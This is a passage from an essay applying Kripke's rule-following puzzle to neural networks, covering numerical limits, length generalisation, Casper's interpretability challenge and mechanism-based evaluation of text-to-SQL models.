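
The second condition calls for an experiment that Kripke thought hopeless for people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, he considered the suggestion that Jones would give the right sums if her brain had enough extra matter, and replied that nobody knows what would happen and that she might go insane. With a network, we can switch from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic and run it again. The stuck counter then reaches 16,777,216, exactly where it should stop if the explanation is right.

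Simon Blackburn suggested that a person can have dispositions for sums too long to attempt, just as a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri although it will never get there. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass would still be the same glass there, whereas the person would need a brain the size of the universe to do those sums. A recurrent network is like the glass because it applies the same update to the millionth digit as to the first. A transformer with a separate learned vector for each position is more like the person, because it has no vectors for positions beyond its limit and someone would have to add them.

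The drifting counter, whose weight is 0.999 instead of 1, fails the test. It would be just as wrong at step 33 in exact arithmetic, because the error comes from the weight, not from rounding. More training might have brought the weight to 1. That would be a reason to say that the training procedure leads towards the rule, but this network had not learned it.

A lookup table fails on the third condition. A table for adding two ten-digit binary numbers has 1,048,576 entries. Extending it to eleven digits takes another 3,145,728 entries, and filling them in requires knowing how to add. The rest of the table also can't be used to correct a wrong entry, because no other entry depends on it.

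The adder that doesn't carry fails more plainly, because its errors don't come from a numerical limit. They occur exactly where a carry would have mattered, at any precision and any length. "Adds without carrying" therefore describes all its answers, including the wrong ones, which "adds, with mistakes" doesn't explain. Finding a short alternative rule that predicts a network's errors isn't always enough reason to stop excusing them, because the stuck counter has such a rule too. But extra precision changes the counter's behavior and not the adder's.

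A network can be said to have learned some rules only if we excuse errors caused by its limited memory. According to Burgess, Kripke explained in his lecture that a finite automaton can add numbers of any length but can't multiply them. An adder only needs to remember a carry, but a multiplier that reads its inputs digit by digit has to remember every digit so far, because later digits will multiply all of them. A recurrent network with 128 hidden numbers of 32 bits each has 4,096 bits of memory, enough for about 2,000 binary digits from each input, so no such network can multiply numbers of every length. This limit wouldn't explain a failure at 50 digits, though. Even a failure at 3,000 digits would be hard to excuse under the second condition, because adding hidden numbers to a trained network means adding weights.

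### Success on longer inputs

Researchers often treat correct answers on inputs longer than those in training as a sign that the network has learned the rule. Such answers rule out a table of the training examples and a method with separate weights for each position, since neither can handle longer inputs. They are also evidence against steady drift, at least up to the length tested.

Other heuristics can easily pass a test of accuracy on long inputs. For example, an adder for binary numbers could work out each carry from only the 20 digit pairs to its right, assuming that no carry arrives from further away. It is exact on numbers of up to 21 digits. On random numbers of 1,000 digits, it makes a mistake only if a carry passes through at least 20 pairs in a row after it starts, which happens in about one sum in 4,300. It would therefore get 99.98% of sums completely right at almost fifty times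 the length at which it is exact, but it would still fail on 1 plus a number made of twenty-one 1s with a 0 in front.

That sum is a much better test than another thousand random ones because this heuristic and addition give different answers on it. Kripke is right that any finite set of answers also fits some function other than addition, but once someone specifies such a function, we can test the network on inputs where the two differ. Price and colleagues trained Neural GPUs that added long random numbers almost perfectly but failed on sums with long carries.

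The 20-digit adder follows the rule of addition, with a limit on length, if someone can raise that limit from 20 to 40 digits without changing anything else. It then meets the three conditions, and the limit is a fair excuse for its errors on longer numbers. If the limit is built into weights that would have to be retrained, the excuse doesn't hold. The outputs can be the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart.

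### A labelling rule stored row by row

In February 2023, Stephen Casper set a challenge to test whether interpretability researchers could recover a program that they had not chosen themselves. He provided a one-layer transformer trained to label pairs of whole numbers x and y, each from 0 to 112, as 0 or 1. The hidden program computed the labels from a score z, which starts at 0:

- add 3 if x² < 200√y
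- subtract 2 if y² < 600√x
- round x^1.5 down, take its remainder on division by 8, subtract 5, and add the result
- add 5.5 if y < 133 − x and z is now below −3

The label is 1 if z is at least 0. For x = 16, the label is 1 when y is between 2 and 48, and 0 elsewhere. For x = 17, it is 1 for every y from 3 upwards. Neighbouring rows can look quite different, but within a row the label changes at most twice.

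The network labelled 98.6% of the 12,769 pairs correctly, but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, concluded that it had not learned the program. They found that two directions in its hidden state largely determined its output. Each depends on a sum of one learned number for x and one for y, and the network mostly outputs 1 if both sums pass a threshold. To test this, they replaced everything their account treated as irrelevant with values from other inputs, and about 94% of the labels stayed the same. In their view, the network had memorised the shapes in compressed form and filled in the gaps, so the program could not be read from the weights.

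The post *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2* disputes the claim that the network has no interesting algorithm. It argues that the network learns which of six patterns each row has, such as "all 1" or "0, then 1, then 0", and roughly where the label changes. The sum of four of the network's 1,024 nonlinear units gave the same label as the whole network on 98.7% of pairs. The post suggests that the network may make mistakes because it places the cut-offs with an imprecise value of y. A simple classifier could recover x perfectly from the hidden state after the attention layer, but it recovered y only 78% of the time.

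Neither account is confirmed. The second post presents its own account as uncertain, and points out that if it is right and the first is wrong, a wrong explanation passed the replacement tests. As a check, its author set the weights of a similar transformer by hand so that it reproduced the labels, which shows that such a mechanism is possible. Casper found the second case compelling too, and remarked on how different the two accounts were. In the replies, the second post's author suggested that they might be compatible, with an algorithm for the row patterns and interpolation for the cut-offs.

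A rough calculation supports the role of interpolation. About half the pairs were held out of training. If each pair had an even chance of being held out, someone who knew the remaining labels in a row could place each cut-off midway between the nearest known 0 and the nearest known 1. They would average about two-thirds of an error per cut-off. With at most two cut-offs in each of 113 rows, they would make no more than about 150 errors, or 1.2% of all pairs. The network made about 180, so its 97.3% accuracy on held-out pairs is no evidence that it uses square roots or remainders. The second post also found no errors in rows with a single label and the most in rows with two changes, as we would expect from interpolation.

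By the three conditions, the network has not learned Casper's program. More precision would not correct the misplaced cut-offs, and the network has no row for x = 200, which the program can answer. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't see this as a failure of interpretability, since they had found out what the network does. Casper agreed in part, but thought the result undermined a common hope that networks learn hidden programs.

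### Judging the mechanism or the answers

If a network can score 98.6% without the intended algorithm, perhaps evaluations should test for the algorithm directly. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, propose this for tasks where people agree on what the right algorithm is. Their example is translating English requests into database queries. The request uses a synonym, such as "url" for a column named "website", so the network should look up the real name in the schema, a description of the database that comes with the request. They trained one model with schemas and an otherwise identical one without:

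| Trained with schemas | Tested with schemas | Names right | Whole query right |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 93.5% | 72.1% |
| no | yes | 83.6% | 10.4% |
| yes | no | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| yes | yes | 99.1% | 94.0% |

The first model got 93.5% of names right without a schema, so it must have relied on patterns in the training data. To detect this from the models' internals, the team changed a name in the schema and applied three checks. The change had to shift the model's preference between answers, restoring the original activation in a single layer had to undo at least 90% of the shift, and the same layer had to do this across examples. The model trained with schemas passed all three checks on 76% of 100 examples, and the other model passed on 59%.

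A pass rate of 59% is high for a model that never saw a schema in training. The first check counts a shift in either direction, so a model might pass because an unfamiliar word disturbs it. The table separates the two models more clearly than the checks do, with a gap in whole queries of 22 points when each model is tested as it was trained and 84 points when both receive schemas. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds need calibrating on networks with known mechanisms, and that inserting activations can restore an answer by a route the model doesn't normally use.

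The opposing view is that a network should be judged by its measured reliability on the intended domain. This resembles the solution Kripke attributed to Wittgenstein, which lets us say that someone means addition if their answers agree with ours in enough cases. The view is also practical, because a person who needs only ten-digit sums can check them all without choosing between rival explanations. Insisting on the intended steps would also penalise a network for finding other steps that work equally well.

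It is hard to decide how many cases are enough. A few dozen correct sums are good evidence that a person has learned to add, because we know roughly how people go wrong. We have no such experience with a network that adds thousand-digit numbers but fails on a long carry. Unless the domain is small enough to check completely, a reliability figure holds only for inputs like those tested, and a claim about other inputs requires some knowledge of the mechanism. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) uses multidigit arithmetic as a test case for gaining such knowledge, and analyses 44 transformers trained on addition, subtraction or both.
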